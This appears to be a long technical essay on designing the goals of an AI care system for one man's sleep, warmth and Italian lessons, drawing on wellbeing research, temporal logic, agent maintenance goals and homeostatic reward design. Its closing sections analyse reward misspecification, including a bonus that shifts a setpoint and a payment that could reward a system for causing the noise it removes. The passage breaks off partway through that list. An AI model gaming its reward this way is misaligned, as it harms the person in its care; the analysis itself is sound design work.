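The wording of a questionnaire can also create a second dimension. *How Does the Valence of Wording Affect Features of a Scale?* examined versions of a student burnout questionnaire and found that positively worded items clustered together, as did negatively worded ones, beyond what burnout itself explained. The effect was stronger for the negative items. Illness questionnaires consist mostly of negative statements and wellbeing questionnaires mostly of positive ones, so part of the gap between the two may come from wording.

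Evidence from outside questionnaires is divided. According to *The nature of the relation between mental well-being and ill-being*, the genetic influences on the two correlate at between −0.60 and −1.00, which is close to treating them as opposite ends of a single scale. The environmental influences that differ between members of a family correlate at only −0.05 to −0.30, though this is partly due to measurement error. Some personality traits are also linked more strongly to one than to the other. Agreeable people report higher wellbeing (0.25) but hardly any less ill-being (−0.02), but loneliness is linked about equally strongly to both. Surveys in 157 countries show that negative emotions have grown markedly more common since about 2010, while wellbeing has stayed fairly stable.

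A care system can change the man's surroundings but not his genes, so the environmental figures are the relevant ones, and they give the most support for two dimensions. Treatment studies come closest to directly testing what happens when somebody intervenes. In a meta-analysis that the same review describes, psychotherapy for depression reduced symptoms by 0.60 standard deviations and improved quality of life and similar measures by 0.33. Programmes designed to raise wellbeing raised it by 0.39, and they reduced depression by the same amount and anxiety by 0.62. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on a similar secondary benefit when they suggest that AI systems aimed at flourishing may also avoid harms. But the secondary benefit of psychotherapy was smaller than its effect on symptoms, so removing a cause of distress may not raise wellbeing by the same amount.

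The debate continues. *Positive psychology is better served by a bivariate rather than bipolar conceptualization* (2024) defends two dimensions in a reply to Zhao and Tay. *The diversity of well-being indicators* argues that the choice depends on purpose, because a single score is easier to use but hides differences that separate scores reveal. The second view seems about right. The choice hardly matters for the care system, though, because neither side of the two-continua model corresponds to one kind of goal.

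The 2025 review also describes the *wellbeing-illbeing structural model*, which makes this easy to see. It divides wellbeing into "well-staying", in which a person has what they wanted, and "well-moving", in which they are getting closer to it. It divides ill-being into "ill-moving", in which they are in danger of losing something they value, and "ill-staying", in which they have lost it. The man is well-staying while he is rested and warm, and well-moving as his Italian improves. When the boiler starts to bang he is ill-moving, and after a month of broken nights he is ill-staying. The scheme is conceptual, but if it is even roughly right, protective goals account for one of the two kinds of wellbeing and both kinds of ill-being.

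### Losses and gains

Loss aversion is the finding that best fits the reference-point criterion. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Economists express the difference as a ratio, λ. If λ is 2 and nothing else distorts the choice, a person will risk 100 euros on a coin flip only if he could win at least 200. On this account, losing an hour of sleep should matter more to the man than gaining one.

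Researchers disagree about the size of λ, the weight people give to losses relative to gains. Kahneman and Tversky estimated it at 2.25 in 1992, from a sample of 25 graduate students. Alexander Brown and colleagues found an average of about 1.96 in a 2024 meta-analysis of 607 estimates from 150 articles. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart reanalysed the raw data from a smaller set of studies of risky choices and got 1.31. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that inertia explains much of what researchers had attributed to loss aversion, since people who keep what they have may just not bother to change. Losses probably weigh more on average, but the evidence, most of which comes from small sums of money, doesn't support a fixed factor of two that a designer could copy into a care system.

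Even a large loss-aversion coefficient (λ) would not be enough to show that people have two separate systems of value. Prospect theory uses one value curve, which is steeper below the reference point than above it, so a person can treat keeping and gaining differently while measuring both in the same units. The reference point also doesn't quite match the line between protective and positive goals. A man who has slept five hours a night for years may well regard 7.5 hours as a gain, although the goal of getting him there is protective.

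### Whether removing stressors is good for people

Protective goals have so far been based on the assumption that a person is better off near a fixed setpoint and away from whatever disturbs it. Biologists have qualified both parts of this assumption.

The body can adjust its own setpoints. Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term *allostasis* in 1988 for regulation that changes its targets in anticipation of demand, as when blood pressure rises before physical effort. A fever is a raised setpoint, which is why a patient at 38 degrees can shiver. A care system that treated every departure from the previous day's normal readings as a fault would often work against the man's body, for example when his temperature falls in the evening as he gets ready to sleep.

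Such shifts can also be harmful. Henry (2025) draws on the theory of *opponent processes*, in which a pleasant experience sets off a weaker but longer unpleasant reaction. If the experience repeats too quickly, these reactions build up and the person's normal mood sinks. When a sensor records a new normal, the reading doesn't show whether the change is a healthy adjustment or this kind of harm.

*Hormesis*, in which small doses help and large ones harm, complicates the other half of the assumption. Henry, who uses the idea to limit how often an AI system repeats an action, cites an analysis of 12 observational studies in which coffee was associated with a lower risk of depression up to 600 millilitres a day and a higher risk above that. This is weak evidence about coffee, because moderate coffee drinkers may differ from other people in many ways. Physical effort has been studied in experiments.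 In 2007 Patrick Kortebein and colleagues kept about a dozen healthy older adults in bed for ten days, and they lost nearly a kilogram of lean tissue from their legs. A care system that spared the man every flight of stairs would have a similar effect on him, but more slowly.

It is much less certain whether psychological stress works the same way. The best-known evidence is a 2010 study by Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Silver, which followed a national sample of 2,398 Americans for several years. People who had been through some serious adversity had less distress and higher life satisfaction than people who had been through either a great deal or none. In a later laboratory study, Seery and colleagues found a similar curve in how people coped with holding a hand in ice-cold water.

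That curve is not enough to justify leaving stressors alone, for several reasons. The participants reported their past adversity from memory, and people who are doing well may remember or count events differently. Few adults have had no adversity at all, so the surprising end of the curve comes from a small and possibly unusual group. Uri Simonsohn showed in 2018 that the usual statistical test for such curves, which adds a squared term to the equation, often indicates a U-shape where none exists. Even if the curve is real, it compares people with different histories, so it does not show that a misfortune would make someone with little past adversity stronger, or that a helper should hold back when one occurs.

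The bed-rest experiment suggests that it is more useful to ask whether a particular stressor builds an ability the person wants than to ask how much stress is good. Climbing stairs keeps the man's legs strong. Stumbling through a conversation with an Italian waiter is uncomfortable, but it is how he learns, so a system that removed every discomfort would also remove his positive goal. Being woken by the boiler at three in the morning builds no obvious skill, so repairing it is safe advice on any of these theories.

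### From two dimensions in people to the objectives of a machine

Even if people have two dimensions of wellbeing, a system that looks after them can have a single objective. A designer could score the man's distress and his flourishing separately and then combine them, for example by subtracting twice the distress score from the flourishing score. One point less distress would then be worth two points more flourishing. Whether that weighting, or any weighting, is acceptable is a moral question that correlations between questionnaires can't settle.

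The inference also fails in the other direction, because a single dimension can have two kinds of objective. Temperature is one dimension, yet a designer might give the system an absolute floor of 16 degrees for the man's safety and, above it, a mild preference for 21. The case for separating the two objectives depends on how bad the worst outcomes are and how far the designer trusts the system to make trade-offs, not on how many dimensions human wellbeing has.

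The human evidence does support the more modest requirement of measuring both sides. A system that tracks only what is wrong with the man could repair the boiler, see his distress fall and conclude that he is well. He might be sleeping soundly and still be languishing. Asking him now and then what he is looking forward to would take very little effort.

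## Goals over time: reaching, keeping and repairing a state

The care system keeps a growing record of the man's sleep, warmth and Italian. To act on it, the system needs each goal in a form it can check against a sequence of readings. Computer scientists who verify programs use *temporal logic* for this. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, and its two basic operators correspond closely to reaching a state and keeping one.

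### "Eventually" and "always"

A *trace* is a sequence of states, one for each moment the system observes the world. In linear temporal logic, the simplest version, a formula is true or false of a whole trace. "Eventually p", written ◇p, is true if p holds now or at some later moment. "Always p", written □p, is true if p holds now and at every later moment. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write an achievement goal as ◇p and a maintenance goal as □p. The man's wish to learn Italian becomes ◇(he can hold a conversation in Italian), and the system's goal for his rooms becomes □(the rooms are between 20 and 22 degrees).

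Each operator can be defined in terms of the other. □p means the same as ¬◇¬p, because the rooms are always warm exactly when there is no moment at which they are not warm. The second formula still describes keeping a state, even though it uses the operator for reaching one. ◇¬p means that the rooms are eventually not warm, and the first ¬ means that this never happens.

Some goals involve both reaching a state and keeping one. "p until q" requires q to come true at some point and p to hold at every moment before that, so it can express keeping the flat quiet until the man wakes. Yao, Alechina and Logan (2024), in *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, give the example "travel to location A while not exceeding a gradient of 5%". The care system might similarly have a goal with a positive part, helping the man reach conversational Italian, and a protective part, never letting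 a lesson run past ten in the evening.

### Safety and liveness

Researchers also sort formulas by what can be learned about them from a finite record. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished *safety* properties, which require, roughly, that something bad never happens, from *liveness* properties, which require, roughly, that something good eventually happens. A property here is a set of traces, and "bad" means whatever the property excludes, whether or not it is dangerous.

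If a trace violates a safety property, it does so by some definite moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. "The rooms are always warm" is a safety property. If the thermometer reads 17 degrees one night, the formula is false even if the rooms are warm the next day. A liveness property is one that any finite record could still go on to satisfy. "He eventually speaks Italian" is a liveness property, because he may still learn after any number of years without success.

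Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, who gave liveness an exact definition in 1985, proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. This complicates the apparent match between safety and protective goals, and between liveness and positive ones. To prove the result, take any property P, and call the beginning of a trace hopeless if no continuation of it is in P. Let S be the set of traces that never have a hopeless beginning. S is a safety property, because every trace outside S has a hopeless beginning, and no continuation of that beginning is in S. Let L contain every trace in P and every trace outside S. L is a liveness property, because a beginning that isn't hopeless has a continuation in P, and all continuations of a hopeless one are outside S. A trace in both S and L must be in P, and every trace in P is in both.

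The goal "the flat stays quiet until he wakes" has a safety part, that there is no noise before he wakes, and a liveness part, that he does wake. Since one goal can contain both, we can't sort every goal as either safety or liveness.

### Repairs and deadlines

Some clearly protective goals are not safety properties. Nobody sleeps well every night, so "he always sleeps well" would probably be false within weeks. A more realistic goal is "whenever he sleeps badly, he eventually sleeps well again". Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write this form as □(¬p → ◇p), where the arrow means "if ... then". It is a liveness property because, after any run of bad nights, sleeping well from tomorrow onwards would still satisfy it.

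The formula is also weaker than it sounds, because one good night a year, for ever, would satisfy it. If p does not hold now, the formula only requires p to hold later, so it is equivalent to □◇p, "there is always a good night now or still to come". *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* describes maintenance goals as "(safety) properties" but concentrates on those that an agent restores after a violation. Without a time limit on restoration, those goals are liveness properties instead.

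Adding a time limit can change whether a goal is a safety property. "Whenever he sleeps badly, he sleeps well again within three nights" becomes permanently false after four bad nights in a row, so it is a safety property. The same applies to positive goals such as "He can hold a conversation in Italian by 30 June", which becomes permanently false if the date passes and he still can't.

| Goal | Can a finite record prove failure? | Can a finite record prove success? |
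|---|---|---|
| He eventually speaks Italian | no | yes |
| He speaks Italian by 30 June | yes | yes |
| The rooms are always warm | yes | no |
| The rooms are warm every night until 31 March | yes | yes |
| Whenever he sleeps badly, he eventually sleeps well again | no | no |
| Whenever he sleeps badly, he sleeps well again within three nights | yes | no |

A finite record can prove that some goals have failed but not others, and both groups include protective and positive goals. This formal distinction therefore doesn't support the claim that protective and positive goals differ in kind. In practice the overlap is even larger, because nearly all of a care system's goals should have deadlines. Without a deadline, the system could let the man sleep badly for years and never violate its goal.

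As the success column shows, meeting a deadline ends some goals but not others. Once the man speaks Italian in June, the system can stop working on that goal. Recovering on time from forty bad nights does not guarantee recovery from the forty-first. A protective goal can also finish if someone sets an end date, as with the rooms until 31 March, but the need for sleep or warmth is lifelong. The designer therefore has to make sure the system keeps checking.

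### Goals that an agent drops and goals that it keeps

A formula only separates acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. The formula "the rooms are always warm" can be true on a mild night without any action by the system. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore add that a goal is something the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about, which raises the question of when the effort should stop.

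*Belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents are programs in which this decision is explicit. They store beliefs about the world, goals, and plans for pursuing those goals. A typical agent picks a plan from a library to suit its current circumstances. If the plan fails, the agent keeps the goal and can try another plan. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) describes agents in which goals trigger plans and changes in belief trigger reactive rules.

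Van Riemsdijk and colleagues give each goal conditions under which the agent activates, suspends or drops it. An agent drops an achievement goal when it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it no longer can. More effort after success would add nothing, because "eventually p" stays true of the trace whatever happens next. A maintenance goal has no condition for dropping it, because p can fail again later. The agent suspends the goal while it believes p and activates it again when it believes ¬p.

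Once the man has learned Italian, keeping it becomes a protective goal. The designer has to make the system adopt a maintenance goal when it drops the achievement goal. Otherwise the system won't respond if he starts to forget.

In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' basic version, the agent checks an achievement goal both while a plan is running and afterwards, but it checks a maintenance goal only when no plan is running. A system with a maintenance goal that had started a three-hour heating plan would therefore finish it even if the rooms were warm after one hour, and might overshoot 22 degrees. This problem is specific to the basic version, since a designer could add a check during the plan.

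The two kinds of goal also need different measures of progress. In *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*, Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith (2015) use a simulated Mars rover that must keep its battery at 30% or more while it explores a rock and a canyon. One measure, "recovery complete", is 0% when the charge falls below 30% and 100% once the rover has recharged. The other, "permanently complete", estimates how close the rover is to no longer needing the goal. It is 50% when the rover has explored the rock. The rover then finds four targets in the canyon, and the estimate falls to 20% because the rover has now finished only one of five tasks. Halfway through a 150-night winter, the goal of heating the man's flat could be fully "recovery complete" but only 50% "permanently complete".

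### Repairing a lapse and preventing one

An agent can pursue a maintenance goal by *reactive* maintenance, which repairs a lapse, or by *proactive* maintenance, which looks ahead and tries to prevent one. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) describes both as movements between two states of the goal, Monitoring and Active.

In the man's flat, reactive maintenance would work like this:

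1. The rooms are at 21 degrees. The goal is in the Monitoring state, so the system reads the thermometer and does nothing else.
2. At two in the morning the reading falls to 19.5 degrees. The goal becomes Active, and the system adopts a *recovery goal* of getting the rooms back into the range.
3. The system chooses a plan, such as turning up the radiator. If the plan fails, it tries again or tries another.
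4. When the rooms reach 20 degrees, the system drops the recovery goal, and the maintenance goal returns to Monitoring.

Proactive maintenance adds a prediction:

1. The rooms are still at 21 degrees, but the system uses the weather forecast and the flat's usual heat loss to predict 18 degrees by four o'clock.
2. The goal becomes Active although the rooms are still warm, and the system adopts a *preventive goal*, which succeeds when it no longer predicts a lapse.
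3. It turns the heating up early, and the maintenance goal returns to Monitoring once the predicted temperature stays within the range.

Prevention can also mean doing less. Harland and colleagues' rover can reduce its activity to save charge, and they suggest that an agent suspend or abandon an achievement goal if it knows that pursuing it will violate a maintenance goal. The care system could end an Italian lesson at nine because it predicts that the man would lose sleep if the lesson finished later.

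Recovery and preventive goals are both achievement goals because, as Harland and colleagues point out, in either case the agent is trying to bring about something that isn't yet true. Every action the agent takes to protect a state can therefore be modelled as an attempt to reach one, which supports the view that goals to keep a state and goals to reach one differ only in form. But achievement goals lack the Monitoring state. This state also lets the agent have a goal that it believes is already met, which the programming language with declarative goals described earlier does not allow.

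Proactive maintenance depends on accurate prediction. A preventive goal succeeds when the *predicted* outcome improves, so if the system overestimates how well the flat holds its heat, it will stop heating too soon. Harland and colleagues accept that looking ahead will generally not be fully reliable and will have a limited horizon. Reactive maintenance needs only a sensor and a plan, which helps explain why, according to *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012), almost all BDI platforms handled only that kind. But it can repair the man's sleep only after a bad night. Looking ahead lets the system have the boiler serviced in October, though it may also give an agent reasons to interfere more widely.

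### A rover that looks ahead

*Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in a simulation. A rover visited between 1 and 15 randomly chosen places on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Each move used one unit of a 40-unit battery, and the rover could recharge only at a depot in the centre.

The reactive rover's condition was to have more than 20 units of charge left, which was enough to return from anywhere because no cell is more than about 20 moves from the centre. The proactive rover's condition was to have more charge than it needed to return from its current position. If both rovers were three cells from the depot with 20 units left, the reactive rover would already have broken its condition, while the proactive rover would have far more charge than it needed.

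Wu and colleagues combined each approach with two ways of choosing actions. The older method managed the battery without planning how recharging would fit with the rover's other tasks. The newer one, a form of tree search, simulated many possible sequences of actions before each decision, using 100 rounds of search with 10 simulations each. They averaged the results over 100 runs. Every version reached all its destinations, so they compared how much battery power each used.

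| Rank (least power used first) | Approach to the battery | Method of choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | proactive | tree search |
| 2 | reactive | tree search |
| 3 | proactive | older method |
| 4 | reactive | older method |

With either method, the proactive rover used less power than the reactive one. But the reactive rover with tree search beat the proactive rover without it, and the advantage of tree search grew with the number of places to visit. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the rover's ability to combine errands, for example by serving two goals in one trip. Planning well across all the goals therefore seems to have mattered more in this task than whether the rover recharged before or after its charge fell to a warning level.

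The simulation favoured prediction because every move used exactly one unit of power. The man's sleep is far harder to forecast. The reactive rover also had to meet a stricter condition, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of a smaller reserve. Power use measures how much energy it took to protect the battery, not how reliably each rover protected it.

The tree-search rover's idle behaviour is also relevant to the behaviour test. When it had no places left to visit and its battery condition held, it waited, which Wu and colleagues describe as the best way to maintain the current state. That is true of a battery that loses charge only when the rover moves, but waiting would not keep a flat warm on a frosty night, because the flat loses heat even when the system does nothing.

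### The gardener's promise

A care system's protective goals are also promises to somebody. Researchers on software agents call such a promise a *commitment*, made by a debtor to a creditor. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2023), in *Maintenance commitments*, argue that "always p" is the wrong form for a promise to maintain a state p. Their example is a gardener who agrees to keep a homeowner's lawn green. If the lawn turns brown in a hot week and the gardener treats it until it recovers, most people would say the gardener had kept the promise, even though "the lawn is always green" became false on the first brown day.

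The strict formula also stops being useful after that day. No later work can make it true again, so it ranks a gardener who restores the lawn no higher than one who leaves. Similarly, if a care system's goal is "the rooms are always between 20 and 22 degrees", one cold hour in November makes the goal impossible to meet, and the formula itself then gives the system no reason to heat the flat for the rest of the winter.

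Telang and colleagues instead define a maintenance commitment by its debtor, its creditor and four conditions: one that starts it, one to maintain, one that ends it and one that counts as failure. In the lawn example, the gardener owes the homeowner a green lawn from the signing of the contract until its end, and a dead lawn counts as failure. When the lawn turns brown, the commitment enters a state called Sustain, in which the gardener has to restore the lawn. It leaves that state when the lawn is green again. If the lawn dies first, the gardener has violated the commitment.

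This fits ordinary promises better, but it may now be too lenient. A lawn could stay brown from June to September without violating the commitment, as long as it didn't die. The commitment would even count as satisfied if the contract ended while the lawn was still brown. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, the safety part of the promise is that the lawn doesn't die during the contract, and the liveness part is that every brown spell ends. The rules for violation enforce only the safety part. Telang and colleagues handle the liveness part by assuming that an agent's maintenance goals never stay Active indefinitely.

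A designer can close this gap by adding a time limit to the failure condition, such as "dead, or brown for four weeks". For the man's sleep, failure could mean four bad nights in a row, which brings back the three-night deadline for recovery. If the limit is too short, ordinary bad luck will count as failure, and if it is too long, the man can lose a lot of sleep before the goal counts as failed.

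A commitment also gives the two parties different powers, which a goal held by the system alone would not. The creditor can release the debtor at any time without a violation, but a debtor who cancels a commitment already in force violates it. If the man chooses a cooler flat, he releases the system from its promise, but if the system lowers the norm on its own, it breaks that promise.

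## One reward function for both kinds of goal

A commitment determines when the care system has failed the man, but not how it should use a free evening when he is short of sleep and would also like an Italian lesson. To decide, the system has to compare an hour spent on his sleep with an hour spent on his Italian. The usual method is to express both goals in one number and choose the action that makes it largest. If this works for every goal, the same method can handle protective and positive goals, and they differ mostly in form.

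### Squared deviations and logarithms

Pihlakas's January 2025 post proposes this reward:

Reward = −Σᵢ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

For each variable *i*, the system squares the deviation from the target and multiplies it by a weight *w*, which reflects how important the variable is. The reward is minus the sum of these results, so the best possible reward is 0, when every variable is on target. If the man slept 2 hours too little, his rooms are 1 degree too cold and both weights are 1, the reward is −(4 + 1) = −5. Sleeping 2 hours too long would also lower the reward by 4.

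The weights also have to convert units. Squaring a shortfall of 2 hours gives 4, but squaring the same shortfall in minutes gives 120² = 14,400, so the weight for sleep has to be 3,600 times smaller to keep the same balance with temperature. Dividing each deviation by its own scale first, as in the greenhouse example, avoids this problem.

Because deviations are squared, one large deviation is penalised more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. One variable that is 3 units off adds a penalty of 9, while three variables that are each 1 unit off add 3 in total. These penalties are quadratic, although Pihlakas elsewhere calls them exponential. Doubling a deviation multiplies its penalty by four. A truly exponential penalty, such as one that doubles with every extra unit, would eventually grow much faster and so discourage extremes more strongly. At 20 units off, the squared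 penalty is 400 and the doubling one is over a million.

For goals without an upper limit, Pihlakas recommends a utility with diminishing returns, usually a logarithm. If *h* is the number of hours of Italian lessons, their value could be ln(1 + *h*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The first hour is worth 0.69, the second adds 0.41 and the third 0.29. The total never stops growing, but its growth slows. Both this curve and the squared penalty are concave, meaning that each further unit is worth less than the one before, but the squared penalty has a peak, beyond which more does harm.

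When a designer adds the scores for both kinds of goal together, large deviations in basic needs outweigh almost anything else. Being 2 hours short of sleep subtracts 4 from the total, and it would take about 54 hours of lessons to add 4. Being 3 hours short subtracts 9, which would take about 8,100 hours of lessons to offset. Pihlakas expects basic needs to dominate in this way, and he doubts that designers also need a strict ranking of goals.

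### Dividing three hours

Suppose the man is two hours short of sleep and the system has three hours to divide between his sleep and his Italian. Each hour it spends on his sleep, for example by keeping the flat dark and quiet, makes up one of the missing hours. Each hour it spends on his Italian gives him an hour's lesson.

| Hours already spent on that goal | Gain from one more hour on sleep | Gain from one more hour of lessons |
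|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.29 |

The system chooses the largest gain available for each hour. It assigns the first hour to sleep, for a gain of 3, and the second to sleep as well, because the gain of 1 is more than the 0.69 from a lesson. A third hour of sleep would make him oversleep, for a loss of 1, so the system assigns the last hour to a lesson.

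With linear values, by contrast, if an hour of sleep is worth 1 and an hour of lessons 1.2, all three hours go to lessons and the man stays 2 hours short of sleep. If the designer swaps the two values, all three go to sleep, including an hour he doesn't need. The concave version is much less sensitive to these choices, which is an advantage because nobody knows the right values exactly. The designer would have to multiply the value of lessons by about 2.5 before a second hour of lessons replaced the second hour of sleep, and by more than 10 before lessons took all three hours.

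The squared penalty is weak close to the target, however. If the system can divide its time more finely, it stops working on sleep before the shortfall is gone, because making up the last few minutes adds almost no reward. The split of the three hours that earns the most reward is about 1 hour 47 minutes on sleep and 1 hour 13 minutes on Italian, which leaves the man 13 minutes short. That hardly matters for sleep, but the same thing happens whenever another goal competes for the system's time, so a squared penalty keeps variables near their targets rather than exactly on them. Where the limit has to be firm, the designer also needs a constraint.

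A designer could also use a squared deviation for Italian, with a target of, say, 100 lessons, but this works badly. Suppose the rooms are 2 degrees too cold. Warming them gains 4, but the first lesson reduces the Italian deviation from 100 to 99 and gains 10,000 − 9,801 = 199, so the system would teach the man Italian before it heated his flat. A weight of 0.02 would bring the first lesson down to 3.98, but the last lesson would then be worth only 0.02, so the system would have little reason to finish the course. Squared penalties give the most reward for progress on whatever is furthest from its target, which suits a need that is in danger but not an ambition that the man has only just begun to pursue.

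One formula can therefore contain both kinds of goal, but the designer must choose the right term for each. The choice depends on the goal's shape, not its reference point, so the positive goal of making 100 paperclips gets a squared term and the protective goal of keeping a dying language alive gets a logarithm. The formula also doesn't include history, so the penalty is 4 whether the man lost two hours of sleep last night or has slept two hours too little for years.

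### Paying for the fall in drive

Pihlakas's formula penalises the system for being off target, whereas *homeostatic reinforcement learning* rewards an agent for getting closer to its target. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) developed this approach in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* to explain how animals might learn by trial and error to meet their needs.

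They describe an animal's internal state as a list of variables, H = (h₁, h₂, …), with a setpoint for each, H* = (h₁*, h₂*, …). The drive is the distance between the two:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents *n* and *m* determine how the drive curves. If both are 2, the drive is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which the drive falls, D(before) − D(after), so an action that increases the drive has a negative reward. Eating is therefore rewarding for a hungry animal but punishing for one that is already full. Researchers still use this definition. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), for example, multiplies the fall in drive by a constant, which changes the size of every reward but not which is largest.

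Suppose the man is 1.5 hours short of sleep and his rooms are 2 degrees too cold. With straight-line distance, the drive is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. If the system warms the rooms first, the drive falls to 1.5, for a reward of 1, and catching up on sleep afterwards earns the remaining 1.5. If the system starts with his sleep, the drive falls only from 2.5 to 2, so the same sleep earns 0.5, a third of what it earns once the rooms are warm.

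Keramati and Gutkin want their model to have this property because one need can suppress another in animals, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The property is harder to justify in a care system, since losing sleep is no less harmful to the man when he is also cold. With Pihlakas's sum of squares, making up the 1.5 hours of lost sleep gains 2.25 whatever the temperature.

A curved penalty also makes losses weigh more than gains. If the man is 1 hour short of sleep and the penalty is the square of the shortfall, losing another hour raises the penalty by 3, but gaining one lowers it by only 1. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, list aversion to both risk and loss among the consequences of a suitably curved drive. A single mechanism can therefore produce a difference between keeping and gaining. This is not quite the loss aversion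 of prospect theory, because the ratio of loss to gain falls from 3:1 to 5:3 when he is 2 hours short. Holding it at a fixed λ would need a separate adjustment to the reward.

Learning Italian for its own sake doesn't fit this framework easily, because that goal has no setpoint. Homeostatic reinforcement learning is currently a theory of protective goals. Keramati and Gutkin say that it covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and that extending it to social rewards or novelty remains a challenge.

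### Harm followed by repair

Paying for improvement might seem to invite a system to make things worse first. The arithmetic prevents this. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on up to D_T at the end. Without discounting, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every drive between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last remain. This is a *telescoping* sum. If the system lets the rooms fall 3 degrees below the setpoint and then heats them back to it, it receives a reward of −3 and then +3, for a total of 0.

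Unfortunately, a night in which the flat cools to 10 degrees and returns to 21 by breakfast scores the same as a night at 21 degrees throughout. Keramati and Gutkin point out that, without discounting, an animal would be indifferent between two courses of action with the same end result, even if one threatened its survival along the way.

They solve this by discounting. With a discount factor γ below 1, each drive along the way appears as −D₁ in one reward and as +γD₁ in the next, so it no longer cancels completely. For any path that ends at the setpoint, the total becomes

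D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent maximizes its reward by keeping the sum in the second bracket as small as possible. That sum is the discounted total of all deviations from the setpoint, so seeking reward and staying close to the setpoint are the same objective. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) proves the equivalent result for continuous time.

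Suppose one step is an hour and γ is 0.9. Letting the rooms cool by 3 degrees and reheating them an hour later now gives a net penalty of 3 − 2.7 = 0.3. Waiting eight hours to reheat them raises the penalty to 1.71, because the reward for reheating is discounted more.

How well this protects the man depends on γ, which designers often choose for other reasons. Suppose the system could give him a lesson worth 0.69 in reward by neglecting the heating. With γ at 0.9, the lesson would outweigh about two and a half hours in rooms 3 degrees too cold. With γ at 0.99, it would outweigh 26 hours. A designer who wants cold hours to count should penalise them directly.

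### Two ways of writing one objective

Yoshida and colleagues mention a connection between homeostatic rewards and *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer gives each state a number, its *potential* Φ, and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward at every step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this works because the potentials of later states cancel out in the total, so from a given starting state the extra rewards add the same amount for every policy.

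This makes it possible to compare paying for improvement with charging for deviation. Let the potential be −D, so that a state close to the setpoint has a high potential. If D is the drive before a step and D′ the drive after it, the homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The first part is a shaping term, which does not affect which policy is best. The second is a penalty proportional to the remaining deviation. In a process that never ends, rewarding an agent for reducing its drive is therefore the same objective as penalising it slightly for its drive at every step. An agent may still learn more easily from one of these rewards than from the other.

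The split also shows how a designer could remove a protective goal by accident. Someone who knows the theorem might add the missing γ to the homeostatic reward, leaving only D − γD′. Every course of action would then have the same total reward in the long run, and the system would have no reason to prefer a warm flat to a cold one. It would even receive a small reward for doing nothing. With γ at 0.99 and the rooms 3 degrees too cold, that reward would be 3 − 2.97 = 0.03 an hour.

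*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes the same effect in an agent learning to reach a goal. The agent gets a small bonus at each step, even when it bumps into a wall, and the bonus is larger the further it is from the goal. If the designer adds a constant to the potential, standing still brings a penalty instead. Under the theorem, neither version changes the best policy, but the two may lead to different behaviour early in training, when the agent has learned little about what comes later.

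### Acting before a deviation

Agent programs need separate rules for repairing a lapse and preventing one, but an agent rewarded for reducing its drive can learn to do both. Keramati and Gutkin based one simulation on experiments in which alcohol injections lowered rats' body temperature. The simulated agent received a signal an hour before each injection and could respond by raising its temperature or by doing nothing. At first the injections made its temperature drop sharply. Over many trials the agent learned to warm up in advance, which raised its temperature slightly above the setpoint but avoided a larger deviation later. If a signal came without an injection, this response left the agent too warm.

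The care system could learn in the same way to heat the flat before a frosty night. According to Yoshida and colleagues, this is worthwhile when the early deviation adds less to the total than it later prevents. No one has to write a rule for this, but the system needs to experience enough cold nights to discover that heating early helps, whereas a programmer's rule would protect the man from the first cold night onward.

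### Three ways to reward the removal of a stressor

Homeostatic rewards become less reliable when a designer adds a fixed reward for an action. Keramati and Gutkin do this deliberately to model overeating. The reward for each portion of very tasty food is the usual fall in drive plus a constant, *T*. If the drive is the squared deviation from the setpoint and each portion contains an amount *K*, the animal behaves as though its setpoint were higher by *T*/(2*K*).

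A well-meant bonus could have the same effect on heating. Suppose the setpoint is 21 degrees and the system gets a bonus of 2 each time it warms the rooms by 1 degree. Going from 21 to 22 raises the squared-deviation penalty by 1, so the bonus leaves a net gain of 1. Going from 22 to 23 raises the penalty by 3, which is more than the bonus, so the system stops at 22. The bonus has moved the target up by 1 degree, which matches the formula.

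A fixed payment does more damage if the system can cause the problem that it gets paid to solve. A designer who wants the care system to deal with noise at night could write the goal in three ways:

- **A penalty while the noise lasts.** Each step with noise costs 1.
- **A payment for each removal.** The system earns 1 whenever it stops a noise.
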